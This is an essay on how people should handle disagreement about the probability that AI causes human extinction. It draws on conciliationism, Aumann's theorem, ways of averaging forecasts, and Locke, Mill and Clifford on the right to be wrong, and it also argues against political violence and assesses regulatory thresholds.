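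An epistemic peer is someone as well informed as you and as good at judging the question. Conciliationism is the view that you should move your opinion towards a peer's when you disagree. Its strictest version, the equal weight view, requires you to count the peer's opinion exactly as much as your own. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) quotes the philosopher Adam Elga's argument for it. Suppose you and a friend are peers at arithmetic, and you could reasonably stay 70% confident of being right every time you disagreed. Elga finds it absurd that after a hundred disagreements you could conclude that you had been right in about seventy of them, and so were better at arithmetic, without ever checking an answer with a calculator.

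On the steadfast view, you may keep your estimate when a peer disagrees. Kelly, who defends a mild form of this view, objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence people started from. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer carelessly arrives at 0.7 and another at 0.9. On the equal weight view, they should both move to 0.8, and that credence then counts as reasonable even though both misread the evidence. Kelly would weigh a peer's opinion along with the rest of the evidence, where it can still count for a lot. A mathematician with a correct proof should become less confident in it if every colleague she shows it to thinks it is unsound.

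Kelly's view is the more plausible account of what the evidence supports, but it is hard to follow in practice. Ines and Tom each believe they are the one who read the evidence correctly, and telling the better reader to hold firm doesn't help them find out who that is. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* points out a problem with the equal weight view too. Kelly and its other opponents seem to be the peers of its defenders, so by their own rule the defenders should be much less sure of it. On either view, Ines should change her estimate at least somewhat if Tom really is her peer.

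### What the bill has that extinction lacks

The diners know how often each of them has been right, but nobody has a record of correct extinction estimates. Ines has to judge Tom by other things, such as his opinions on whether training can give an AI safe goals and how fast institutions adapt. But she disagrees with him about those too, and if she thinks he is wrong about most of them, she will expect him to be wrong about extinction and won't count him as a peer. He will do the same to her. Some conciliationists accept this. It makes their view much less demanding than it first looks, since people end up deferring mostly to those who already agree with them.

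Ines can partly avoid this by judging Tom on matters that don't depend on the dispute. She can check his short-term forecasts, or see whether he can describe her view in a way she would endorse. In the studies described earlier, neither test gave either side good grounds for dismissing the other.

The answers are also much further apart. The odds at 90% are about 9,000 times the odds at 0.1%. Christensen and Kelly agree that you may more or less ignore a friend who says that each person owes $450 when the whole bill is less than that. That answer is absurd because everyone at the table can read the total printed on the bill. Many people react to 0.1% or 90% as if it were equally absurd, but nothing so plain rules out either estimate, so their reaction is mostly evidence of how strongly they hold their own view.

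Permissivists may reply that Ines and Tom can both be reasonable. Christensen answers with two doctors who have the same evidence about a patient. One is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 35% confident. If the first doctor admits that her colleague weighed the evidence as well as she did, it is hard to see how she could justify the pain by appealing to her own judgment. An official who thinks 0.1% and 30% are equally well supported would have the same trouble justifying a law based on only one of them.

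### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that two people with the same prior cannot disagree about the probability of an event if their present credences in it are common knowledge. Their prior is the set of credences they would have before getting any information of their own. Their present credences are common knowledge if both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

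An example adapted from one of Aumann's shows how this works. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ada and Ben want to know the chance that it is 1 or 4. Ada learns only whether the card is in the low pair (1 and 2) or the high pair (3 and 4). Ben learns only whether it is card 4. The card is 1, so Ada says 1/2 and Ben says 1/3.

Ben's answer shows everyone that the card isn't 4. If it were 3, Ada would now say 0. She repeats 1/2, so Ben can rule out card 3. He moves to 1/2 as well, and they now agree after exchanging only numbers.

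The general proof is short. Let A be the event and P everything that is still possible given what is common knowledge. P divides into cases that Ada can tell apart, and in each of them her credence in A is q₁, so the prior probability of A within P must be q₁. The same argument for Ben gives q₂. Since they share a prior,

q₁ = p(A, given P) = q₂

Aumann knew that people who respect each other often go on disagreeing despite his theorem. He suggested that their priors might differ, or that each might suspect the other of systematic bias. Both explanations fit the dispute about AI. The two sides in the eight-week study reasoned from different precedents, so they probably never shared a prior. If Ines and Tom still disagree after a long exchange, the theorem gives them a reason to stop trading facts about AI and compare their priors, or their reasons for distrusting each other's judgement.

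### Is lasting disagreement dishonest?

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, draw a harsher conclusion. (This is the same Tyler Cowen whose optimism about AI Alexander criticised.) They argue as follows:

1. Versions of Aumann's result hold even for people who reason imperfectly and don't know each other's exact estimates, as long as they share a prior.
2. Lasting disagreement therefore usually comes from different priors, and especially from each person's assumption that he reasons better than other people.
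3. People disapprove of that assumption when others make it.
4. So most lasting disagreement breaks standards that the people disagreeing apply to everyone else.

Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that such disagreement is dishonest, though they don't mean that people are lying. They argue that people flatter themselves, citing a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They also point out that if two people made full use of each other's opinions, neither could predict whether the other's next estimate would be above or below their own last one. Anyone can predict this for Ines and Tom, which suggests that they aren't making full use of each other's opinions.

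The second step is weakest for AI. Trusting long theoretical arguments more than precedent is a difference in priors, and people can differ this way without flattering themselves. *disagreement comes from the dark world* adds that two honest people can also fail to converge if one wrongly believes the other is dishonest. That must happen often when sceptics suspect that warnings are marketing and worried people suspect that salaries sway the sceptics. Still, the argument gives Ines a useful check. If she discounts Tom because he mostly talks to people who agree with him, she should ask whether the same is true of her.

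### The average of 0.1%, 5% and 90%

Someone who decides to settle on a middle opinion then has to choose one, and Cowen and Hanson note that there are many ways to define it. Suppose three people give 0.1%, 5% and 90%. The median is 5%. The plain average is

(0.1% + 5% + 90%) / 3 ≈ 32%

Another method is to average in odds. One converts each probability to odds, multiplies the three together and takes the cube root, which gives their geometric mean:

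(1/999 × 1/19 × 9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.078

Odds of 0.078 correspond to a probability of about 7%. The two averages also respond very differently to changes in the group:

| Estimates | Plain average | Average in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 90% | 32% | 7% |
| 0.001%, 5%, 90% | 32% | 1.7% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 99% | 35% | 15% |
| 0.1%, 0.1%, 5%, 90% | 24% | 2.6% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 90%, 90% | 46% | 20% |

The plain average is almost the same whether the sceptic says one in a thousand or one in 100,000, but the average in odds is so sensitive to very low estimates that a single estimate of 0%, such as Marc Andreessen's, would reduce it to 0% whatever everyone else said.

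The plain average is correct if exactly one of the three people has the right picture of AI and you have no idea which. A one-in-three chance that the right number is 90% then contributes 30 percentage points to the average. Averaging in odds suits people who have each weighed everything they know. If all three learn something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds also double, which isn't true of the plain average. Averaging in odds has also scored slightly better on Metaculus questions, but those have checkable answers, and few involve such extreme disagreement.

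Going from 7% to 32% multiplies the odds by six. By comparison, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% over eight weeks of debate, which divided the odds by 1.3. So the choice of formula may change "the average expert estimate" more than most arguments about AI would.

For a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, the plain average is a better default, because people who estimate 0.1% and people who estimate 90% mostly hold incompatible pictures of AI. To get 7% from a weighted average, the government would have to give the 90% picture only about a 5% chance of being right and split the rest equally between the other two. That may be the correct judgement, but whoever makes it should defend it openly, not adopt it just because taking a cube root gives 7%.

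Either average can also be wrong because it ignores how much people's evidence overlaps. In a variation on Aumann's coin example, two people who know nothing about a coin's bias each see one toss land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The answer from their combined evidence is also 2/3 if they watched the same toss, but if they watched different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the answer is 3/4, higher than either of them said.

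The effect can be much larger for extinction. Suppose two people both say 10%. If both started at 1% and raised their estimates because of independent evidence, they should move to 55% after sharing it. If both started at 50% and lowered their estimates for independent reasons, they should move to about 1%. If both relied on the same book, they should stay at 10%. Readers can't tell which case applies from a survey that collects only the final numbers.

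### People choose their field because of their view

The table also shows how much the result depends on who is in the group. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that people who fear extinction are more likely to take up the subject, so a group of experts may overrepresent them.

Suppose a thousand able students hear the case for AI risk, and 900 of them put the risk at 1% and 100 put it at 30%. Half of the worried students go into safety research, but only one in a hundred of the others does. The field then has 50 people who put the risk at 30% and nine who put it at 1%, though nobody has learned anything new. If AI companies hire 2% of the worried students and 10% of the others, they get two worried employees and 90 unworried ones. An outsider who asks either group for its expert opinion will get an answer that mostly reflects which students joined it.

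Anthropic probably attracts people with middling estimates of extinction risk. Someone who puts the risk at 95% would hardly want to build the technology, and someone who puts it at 0.01% would find the company's warnings odd. So if its employees' estimates cluster around 10% or 20%, that may partly reflect who is willing to work there.

Once people have chosen a side, they have reasons to stay on it. Employees of AI companies have salaries and shares that depend on building AI, and safety researchers have grants, friends and reputations that depend on the problem being real. Both groups are open to motivated reasoning, which means judging arguments by whether they want the conclusion to be true. But many of the most worried people also have a reason to want to be wrong, because they love technology and hope that AI will cure diseases.

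Listing motives rarely settles a disagreement, because each side can always add another to the other's list. Kelly compares other people's opinions to litmus paper, whose colour is evidence about a liquid only because acids and alkalis turn it different colours. Similarly, an expert's opinion is evidence about the risk only to the extent that she would have said something else if the risk were different. By this test, it is good evidence when people change their minds against their own interests. If a safety researcher decided that alignment was easy and left the field, that would be good evidence of low risk. Hubinger's warning from inside Anthropic is some evidence of high risk, but weaker evidence than the same warning from a colleague who joined to build products, because Hubinger's job is alignment.

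Large numbers of experts also count for less if they all got their opinion from the same place. Kelly borrows an example from G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation mostly accepted a certain distinction while Harvard-trained ones mostly rejected it, evidently because their teachers had persuaded them. A student who follows a good teacher may well be right, but the student's agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion. In Kelly's words, "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Many worried people learned the arguments from Yudkowsky or from the community he started, so a hundred of them should count as far fewer than a hundred separate judgements. Sceptics who are calm because other sceptics are calm should also count as one source.

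### Arguments that nobody went looking for

Selection can bias which arguments get made, as well as who becomes an expert. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, wrote in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into finding arguments that it isn't. An unnamed colleague in the piece compares this to Christian apologetics. Christianity has far more full-time apologists than full-time critics, so even a fair-minded reader may come away thinking the apologists have the better arguments. Someone whose first reaction to AI risk is that it can't exceed one in a million will probably work on something else, so the best case for scepticism may never get written.

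Sempere also describes sceptics who arrive one at a time, each with a personal reason for doubt that the community already has an answer to. The community wins every argument, even though the doubts taken together might have outweighed its case. He recommends gathering the evidence on both sides before weighing it.

The comparison doesn't show that the arguments for risk are wrong. The same colleague points out that biologists also compiled large collections of replies to creationists, and the biologists were right. Unequal effort matters less as a debate gets older, because people usually find the strongest arguments on both sides early. Sceptics have also become better organised since 2023, and the "AI as normal technology" school and the founders of Mechanize have both published long critiques.

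The point is strongest against near certainty, which requires confidence that there are no good objections left to find. Sempere uses it this way. He thinks 80% is too high, but his own estimate is around 10%.

### Modest epistemology

Modest epistemology is the policy of giving more weight to what other informed people think than to one's own reading of the arguments. Yudkowsky attacked it in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that institutions can be wrong when nobody in them gains by being right, and that an outsider can sometimes see this. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money, and he regards Japan's improved growth after the bank changed its policy as confirmation. He also objects that nobody applies modesty consistently, since an atheist who did would have to defer to the billions of people who believe in God.

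The example of religion is an argument only against a crude version of modesty. Most believers did not reach their belief independently, so by Kelly's reasoning their numbers are much weaker evidence than they seem. The Bank of Japan is a better example, but it is a single success that Yudkowsky picked himself, and he was siding with some economists against others. Extinction estimates do fit his description of a subject where nobody gains by being right, but that is a reason to distrust MIRI's estimates as well as everyone else's.

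Gregory Lewis's essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends counting yourself as one of the informed people whose opinions you are combining. The best reason to do this is that being wrong feels the same as being right. Suppose a hundred people are each sure they have noticed something nearly all the experts missed, and five of them have. All hundred find their own arguments compelling, so you can't conclude that you are one of the five because you find yours compelling. People who accept this can still develop their ideas, as a scientist can spend her career on a theory she thinks has a 10% chance of being true.

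That is a good argument for giving some weight to other people's estimates, but it doesn't determine whose. The median estimate was 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey and 0.38% among superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Someone who chooses the group after seeing these numbers can get almost any moderate answer.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI complains, among other things, that people invoke modesty selectively. For example, someone might lower her estimate from 90% to 10% because so many informed people disagree, but not let the superforecasters' estimates lower it further. A sceptic who quotes the superforecasters against Yudkowsky but ignores the AI researchers is also being selective. Such misuse doesn't refute the argument for modesty. The obvious remedy is to choose the group and the method of averaging before looking at the estimates.

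### Experts who never looked

For a long time, most AI researchers ignored the arguments for extinction risk. Each researcher's silence was only weak evidence that the arguments were bad, because busy people ignore most arguments, including good ones. Suppose an expert would ignore a good argument 80% of the time and a bad one 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one expert's silence shifts the odds against the argument by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.8, or about 1.2. If experts who study an argument closely reject good ones 30% of the time and bad ones 90% of the time, one such rejection shifts the odds against it by a factor of 3.

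An expert's opinion should count for much more if they have studied the arguments. Most of Field's respondents didn't know what instrumental convergence was, so their lack of worry is weak evidence against arguments that depend on it. The doubts of the sceptics in the eight-week study are much stronger evidence, because they studied the arguments closely and still weren't persuaded, although the organisers had picked them for their scepticism. The worry of experts like Hinton, who knew the technology as well as anyone and became worried late in his career, is evidence on the other side.

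An outsider who tries to judge the arguments directly may be unable to answer a clever one on the spot, but that is only a weak reason to believe it, particularly when its defenders have had years to practise. One forecaster Sempere quotes remembers taking a while to see why Aquinas's proofs of God's existence fail. An outsider with a week to spare would do better to read a long exchange between two well-informed opponents and note which objections go unanswered.

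### Giving two numbers

When people defer to one another, their published estimates become less useful to everyone who later relies on them. Suppose one person works out an argument and puts the risk at 40%. Nine others would say 2% on their own, but out of respect for her they move halfway, to 21%. This raises the average of the ten published estimates from about 6% to about 23%. A newcomer sees nine people who seem to confirm one another, and may defer to all ten, counting the first person's argument many times over.

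People can prevent this by stating their inside view and their all-things-considered estimate separately. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 6% chance that Tom's picture of AI is right and hers is wrong. Her inside view is 0.1%, and her all-things-considered estimate is

0.94 × 0.1% + 0.06 × 30% ≈ 1.9%

If Tom gives her picture a 20% chance of being right, his two numbers are 30% and about 24%. Sempere makes a similar distinction and has the impression that some of the most worried people never work out the second number.

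Inside views are better for debating and for combining with other people's estimates, because they are less influenced by others' opinions. The all-things-considered estimate is better for decisions, such as whether to take a job at an AI company or vote for a treaty. Giving both also lets readers see how far the speaker has already deferred to others. If readers routinely halve the estimates they hear from worried people, an estimate that already allows for disagreement gets discounted twice, which gives other worried people a reason to exaggerate.

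## Whether there is a right to be wrong about extinction

Suppose Ines has listened to Tom, allowed for the chance that he is right, and still puts the risk far below his 30%. Suppose also that she is mistaken. Many people would say that she has a right to be, but they could mean any of four things:

- Freedom from coercion: nobody may use force or the law to make her change her estimate or hide it.
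- Freedom from social punishment: nobody may sack her, shun her or try to ruin her reputation because of it.
- Freedom from blame: she did nothing wrong in coming to believe it.
- Freedom to act on it: she may do whatever would be acceptable if her estimate were correct.

Each of these can hold without the next. The law should leave a man alone if he believes the earth is flat, but an observatory needn't employ him. A woman who believes her brother is innocent of fraud because she can't bear to look at his accounts may deserve some blame, but her neighbours would be cruel to stop speaking to her. If a doctor whom a father had every reason to trust told him that insulin would poison his diabetic daughter, the father may be blameless for believing it, but a court should still order the hospital to treat her.

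A person's right to her opinion is therefore a good reason not to ban her sceptical book about AI, but it doesn't show that she may build a superintelligence.

### The case for tolerance

John Locke wrote *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) against states that punished people for their religion. He argued that force can't produce belief, because nobody can change their mind on command. Threats only make people pretend. He added that rulers disagree about religion, so if each imposed his own, most people would have to profess a false one. Both arguments apply to extinction estimates. If AI companies sacked everyone who put the risk above 10%, we could learn nothing about the risk by surveying their staff. Governments also haven't shown that they can estimate the risk better than other people.

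Locke's critic Jonas Proast replied, correctly, that force can work indirectly, by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. For example, a law could require AI companies to investigate how their systems might cause a catastrophe and publish what they find, and some of their staff might change their minds as a result. But such a law wouldn't punish anyone for their conclusions, so it is compatible with freedom from coercion as defined here.

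John Stuart Mill gave a different reason for tolerance in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that silencing an opinion harms everyone besides those who hold it, too. The opinion may be wholly or partly true, and even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why they disagree. The history of AI forecasting supports his argument. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress, and Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. If either camp had silenced the other, it would have lost the people best placed to notice its mistakes.

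Mill feared social pressure as much as the law, because it is harder to escape. But he didn't think people had to be friends with someone whose opinions they despised, and he allowed them to warn others. So freedom from social punishment is narrower than freedom from coercion. It protects Ines from an organised attempt to end her career, but not from harsh reviews or from an employer who needs someone with better judgement about AI.

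In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that careful people go on disagreeing, even in free societies, because of what he called the "burdens of judgment". The evidence is complicated and conflicting, people weigh it differently, the concepts are vague, and each person's judgement reflects different life experiences. All of these affect estimates of extinction risk. Rawls concluded that it would be unreasonable for citizens to use the state to impose their religion or philosophy of life on others who reasonably reject it.

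This helps Ines less than it may seem to. Rawls was defending reasonable views, so she would first have to show that hers is reasonable, which depends on how wide a range of estimates the evidence allows. He also didn't think a government must ignore a danger because citizens disagree about its size. A law that requires safety tests doesn't impose a philosophy of life, and people who think the tests are pointless can still say so.

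### Heretics and AI developers

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper compared disagreement about AI risk with religious toleration. On 15 April *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, a rationalist podcast, released an episode called "The Right to be Wrong About Doom".

The comparison is useful partly because the stakes in religious disputes seemed even higher. To someone who believes in hell, a heretic who leads one person astray has done worse than a murderer. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that if rulers may execute people for forging money, they have even more reason to execute heretics, since faith matters more than money. Many Europeans who later rejected this argument still believed in hell, but they had learned from long wars that every side could use it with equal confidence. The possibility that AI will kill everyone is an equally bad reason to silence sceptics about the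 risk. Someone who thinks that AI will cure cancer and ageing could use the same argument to silence Tom, by saying that his warnings will lead to hundreds of millions of deaths.

The comparison with religious toleration fails when people act on their beliefs. Locke thought that a man who strays from the true religion does his neighbour no injury, because he risks only his own soul. An AI developer who is wrong about extinction could kill other people as well as himself, and Locke thought the state should protect people's lives.

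He gave an example of how the state can do that without persecuting anyone. If people may kill a calf for dinner, the state may not stop them from sacrificing one to God. But if disease had wiped out much of the country's cattle, the state could forbid everyone to kill calves for any purpose until the herds recovered. A ban on building superintelligence would be similar. It would apply equally to people who think superintelligence is safe and people who think it is deadly, and wouldn't require anyone to change their mind.

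### Clifford's shipowner

The mathematician William Clifford denied that people may believe whatever they like as long as they are sincere. *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) begins with a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He suspects it needs an expensive overhaul. He gets rid of his doubts by remembering how many voyages it has survived, trusting in Providence, and telling himself it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. The ship goes down with everyone aboard, and he collects the insurance.

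Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths, even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

Someone who isn't worried about AI because the world has never ended before is reasoning much like the shipowner. But the shipowner did wrong by avoiding an inspection because he feared the result, and not every sceptic has done anything like that. The sceptics in the eight-week study typically spent 80 hours on the question and heard from specialists who disagreed with them. Even if they turn out to be wrong, Clifford's example gives us no reason to blame them.

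Clifford also has a less famous example, about people who are too quick to accuse. On an island with a religious minority, a group of agitators publicly charges the minority's teachers with stealing children from their guardians. A commission finds that the teachers are innocent and that the accusers could easily have discovered this themselves. Clifford blames these accusers too, even though they were sincere. Anyone who wants to accuse an AI company's staff of knowingly gambling with everyone's lives should therefore first find out what the staff believe.

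Gideon Rosen argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that people who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. That usually means they knew they ought to check something and didn't. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this happened, but they can tell much more easily that an argument is bad. They should therefore be slower to blame people for being wrong than to say that they are wrong.

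### Whether high stakes call for better evidence

The shipowner risked the lives of one ship's passengers. Someone who risks eight billion lives may seem to need far better evidence for believing that all will be well. Since about 2000, some philosophers have argued that the evidence a person needs for a belief depends on the stakes, a view known as pragmatic encroachment.

Philosophers who think that the stakes affect whether someone knows something often use an example from Keith DeRose. A man wants to deposit a cheque on Friday, but the queue is long. He remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on the deposit, we would say that he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If missing the deposit would be a disaster for his family, most of us would say that he doesn't know and ought to ask, though he has the same evidence. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath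 explain this by saying that you know something only if your evidence is good enough for you to act as if it were true. Others, including Sarah Moss and Rima Basu, argue that what is morally at stake for other people can raise the standard too, even if the believer has nothing to lose.

If they are right, someone who estimates the risk at 1% may be able to say "AI won't kill us all" over dinner, but can't rely on that belief when deciding whether to skip a safety test.

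But higher stakes don't change which probability the evidence supports. If a revolver has one bullet in six chambers, the chance that it fires is 1 in 6 whether someone points it at a melon or at a person. It would be a mistake to raise an estimate from 0.1% to 5% because extinction would be terrible. The stakes should affect how hard people check their estimate and how they act on it. Opponents of pragmatic encroachment likewise say that the man at the bank knows as much as he did before, but has a better reason to double-check. For AI, the two theories recommend nearly the same conduct.

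People who claim that superintelligence will kill everyone also need stronger evidence when they use that claim to argue for halting research that might save millions of lives.

### Harm to others

Mill defended a nearly unlimited freedom of opinion, but he also wrote that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions". He thought society may restrain people to prevent harm to others. If a man wants to cross an unsafe bridge and understands the danger, Mill would leave the decision to him. But a developer of superintelligence would be risking everyone else's life as well as their own.

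*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) applies a similar principle to products. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, Yudkowsky would normally leave the decision to them and the company. If it endangers people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try out different rules. A product that can kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for treaties. One can accept this principle without accepting his view that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

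A low estimate doesn't make the harm negligible. There are about eight billion people, so a 1% chance of extinction means

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths

That is roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. It is an average, and at 1% by far the most likely number of deaths is zero. But governments routinely use such averages to compare dangers, and few dangers they regulate have one so large. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and considers herself an opponent of the "doomers" should, by her own estimate, agree with them that preventing extinction is urgent.

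The 80 million also doesn't show that nobody should build advanced AI. About 60 million people die every year, and AI might eventually prevent many of those deaths. Mill thought that harm to others gives society the authority to interfere, but that society must still work out whether interfering would do more good than harm.

### Five people

The table applies the four freedoms to five invented people. Each percentage is that person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

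| | Free from coercion? | Free from social punishment? | Free from blame? | Free to act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private sceptic, 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless he refused to look at the evidence | Yes, in his own life |
| Columnist, 0.1% | Yes | Yes, but not from criticism | Only if she checked what she tells her readers | Yes, by publishing |
| Head of an AI company, 2% | Yes | Partly: staff and investors may leave | Only if she sought out evidence against her view | Only within limits that others set |
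| Regulator, 0.1% | Yes | Partly: the government may replace him | Only if he looked beyond his own opinion | Only if he can defend it publicly |
| Activist, 99% | Yes | Yes, but not from criticism | Only if he took the objections seriously | Yes, by lawful means |

All five are free from coercion because that freedom concerns only what they believe and say. They differ most in how far they may act on their beliefs. The private sceptic might choose not to donate to AI safety, or save for retirement without allowing for the chance that AI kills him first. If he is wrong, his choices hardly affect anyone else's chance of survival.

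The columnist may influence thousands of people, so she has a greater duty to check her facts. If she says that AI researchers aren't worried, an editor should make her correct it, because the median respondent in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. This wouldn't punish her for having a low estimate, since a columnist who puts the risk at 50% should also have to correct a claim that all researchers agree with her.

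The head of the AI company says openly that AI may cause human extinction, whereas Clifford's shipowner deceived himself about the danger to his passengers. Her estimate implies 160 million expected deaths, and the people at risk haven't agreed to take that risk. Unlike the shipowner, she shares the danger, which is a reason to believe she is sincere, but sharing a risk doesn't let someone consent to it for everyone else.

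Her best defence is that other companies would build the technology anyway and take less care. Suppose the risk would rise from 2% to 2.1% if her company stopped. It then prevents eight million expected deaths by carrying on. Yudkowsky himself accepts part of this defence. He says it is true that another researcher would replace one who quit, "whether or not you consider it an excuse".

But this defends her only against the demand that she stop alone. If she builds AI because her rivals won't stop, she has a strong reason to support a law that would stop everyone, and her defence is much less convincing if her company lobbies against such a law. She also profits from believing that the world is safer with her company in it. Like the shipowner, she should let someone with no stake in the answer check whether she is right.

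The regulator's estimate is one-twentieth of hers, but he has less right to act on it, because he decides on behalf of the public. A regulator in Ines's position should use her all-things-considered estimate of 1.9%, not her inside view of 0.1%. Even a 0.1% risk means eight million expected deaths, and regulators in other fields take far smaller probabilities seriously. Aviation authorities, for example, expect manufacturers to show that failures that would destroy an airliner will happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator who thinks the risk from AI is 0.1% may conclude that a particular law would do too little good, but not that the danger is too unlikely to concern him.

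### Why 99% is not a licence for violence

The activist has the strongest motive to break the rules. Some critics of AI safety argue that anyone who really believed in a 99% chance of extinction would turn to violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that the accused, a 20-year-old, had written about "our impending extinction". Yudkowsky published his essay three days after the attack.

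His argument against violence doesn't depend on a low estimate:

1. Stopping superintelligence would save people only if it worked everywhere, since an AI in another country could kill them just as easily.
2. An attack on one executive, researcher or company wouldn't stop the rest. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him, and if one company failed, others would buy the chips it would have used.
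3. Slowing AI research slightly would only delay extinction slightly. It wouldn't save a proportionate number of lives.
4. Violence costs a movement the sympathy of the public and politicians, whom it needs for an international ban.
5. So violence wouldn't prevent extinction, and would probably make it more likely.

Yudkowsky asks how sure you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies, and answers that it doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

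A calculation shows why the activist's 99% is irrelevant. What matters is how much an attack would change the risk:

extra expected deaths = 8 billion × (risk after the attack − risk without it)

Suppose the activist's remaining 1% hope depends on a treaty, and an attack would cut the chance of getting one from 1% to 0.9%. The risk of extinction would rise from 99% to 99.1%, adding eight million expected deaths. Someone who puts the risk at 99% should therefore be especially careful not to make a treaty less likely.

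The puppy analogy makes the argument look easier than it is. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* pointed out that whoever attacked Altman's house probably thought Altman was helping to cause the danger, whereas nobody thinks puppies cause cancer. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to someone who kills smokers to stop cancer. This analogy is better, and it shows how much the argument depends on the claim that AI executives are replaceable.

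Other commenters disputed Yudkowsky's claim that nonviolent movements do better. One had reviewed the research and was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but gave only a 40% chance that violent ones backfire. Another objected that successful violent movements tend to hide their violence afterwards, and that few academics would want to publish a paper in favour of violence. The evidence that violence backfires is therefore weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. But even if it didn't backfire, attacking one person would not stop AI development in several countries.

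A more serious problem is that an argument based only on consequences gives no protection against someone who misjudges them. An activist who convinced himself that one researcher was irreplaceable could accept everything Yudkowsky says about violence in general and still attack her. Yudkowsky mentions that people may also have moral reasons to refrain, but he doesn't rely on them because some readers would find them unconvincing.

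Those moral reasons are needed, and the activist already accepts one of them. He objects to AI companies because they risk other people's lives on their own private judgement. If he attacks someone because he is sure that it will save the world, he does the same. He would also have to accept that someone who is sure delaying AI will lead to a hundred million deaths has as good a reason to attack him.

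Yudkowsky supports some use of force by governments. He wants a treaty that would keep the specialised chips for advanced AI in a few internationally supervised data centres, and he would have governments destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He says this differs from a firebombing because people can learn what the law forbids and avoid the force, whereas nobody can predict what a lone attacker will object to. A commenter replied that states can be unpredictable too, and that the English Parliament had better legal grounds than the king when it took up arms against Charles I. But the example doesn't justify a lone attacker, who can't make rules and hold people to them as Parliament could.

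None of this limits the activist's right to say 99%. Mill thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the police could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Likewise, the activist may publish an article saying AI companies will kill everyone, but may not shout it to a crowd with firebombs outside Altman's gate. Yudkowsky says his opponents also have a right to believe things that are "obviously false but politically convenient".

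Letting people with high estimates campaign may also help prevent violence. The suspect had posted messages in a forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026), PauseAI said that it uses only nonviolent methods, such as petitions, and warned that worried people are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful outlets. PauseAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but a group's moderators can at least monitor what members write. PauseAI's moderators had flagged one of the suspect's messages as ambiguous and given him a warning.

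### When 5% and 50% lead to the same policy

Much of the argument over the right to a particular number assumes that the number determines what a person will do. Often it doesn't. A measure is worth its cost if the deaths it can be expected to prevent outnumber the deaths it can be expected to cause, for instance by delaying new medicines. Counting only people alive today, that is true when the risk is above

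threshold = deaths caused / (share of the risk removed × 8 billion)

The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Measure | Share of the risk removed | Deaths caused by delay | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 1% | 40,000 | 0.05% |
| A pause of a few years | 10% | 10 million | 1.25% |
| A halt lasting decades | 50% | 300 million | 7.5% |

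With these figures, people at 5% and 50% should both support the tests and the pause, and they disagree only about the long halt. Someone at 0.1% should support the tests but oppose the pause and the halt, so she has more in common with the person at 50% than either might expect. Whether the regulator should support a pause depends on which of his two numbers he uses, because 0.1% is below the threshold for a pause and 1.9% is above it.

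Some campaigners for a pause think that a 5% chance of extinction is more than enough to justify one, and that differences above that level rarely matter. Others have used 10% as the dividing line. *Varieties of Doom*, whose writer has sometimes given 12%, describes how people came to call anyone above 10% a "doomer", on the theory that such a person's choices about AI were already settled. The writer disagrees, and the table supports that. Someone at 12% would favour the long halt if it removed half the risk, but not if it removed a quarter, since the threshold would then be 15%. She might well be less sure of how much a halt would help than of her p(doom).

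People's values also affect how high a risk they think justifies regulation. The threshold will be lower for someone who cares about all the people who might live in future centuries, because extinction would prevent those lives too. It will be much higher for someone who thinks governments should interfere only with nearly certain harms, but few people apply that standard elsewhere. Restaurants have to follow hygiene rules even though any given meal is very unlikely to poison anyone. A person who estimates the risk of extinction at 5% and opposes all regulation of AI should explain why superintelligence should be regulated less strictly than restaurants.

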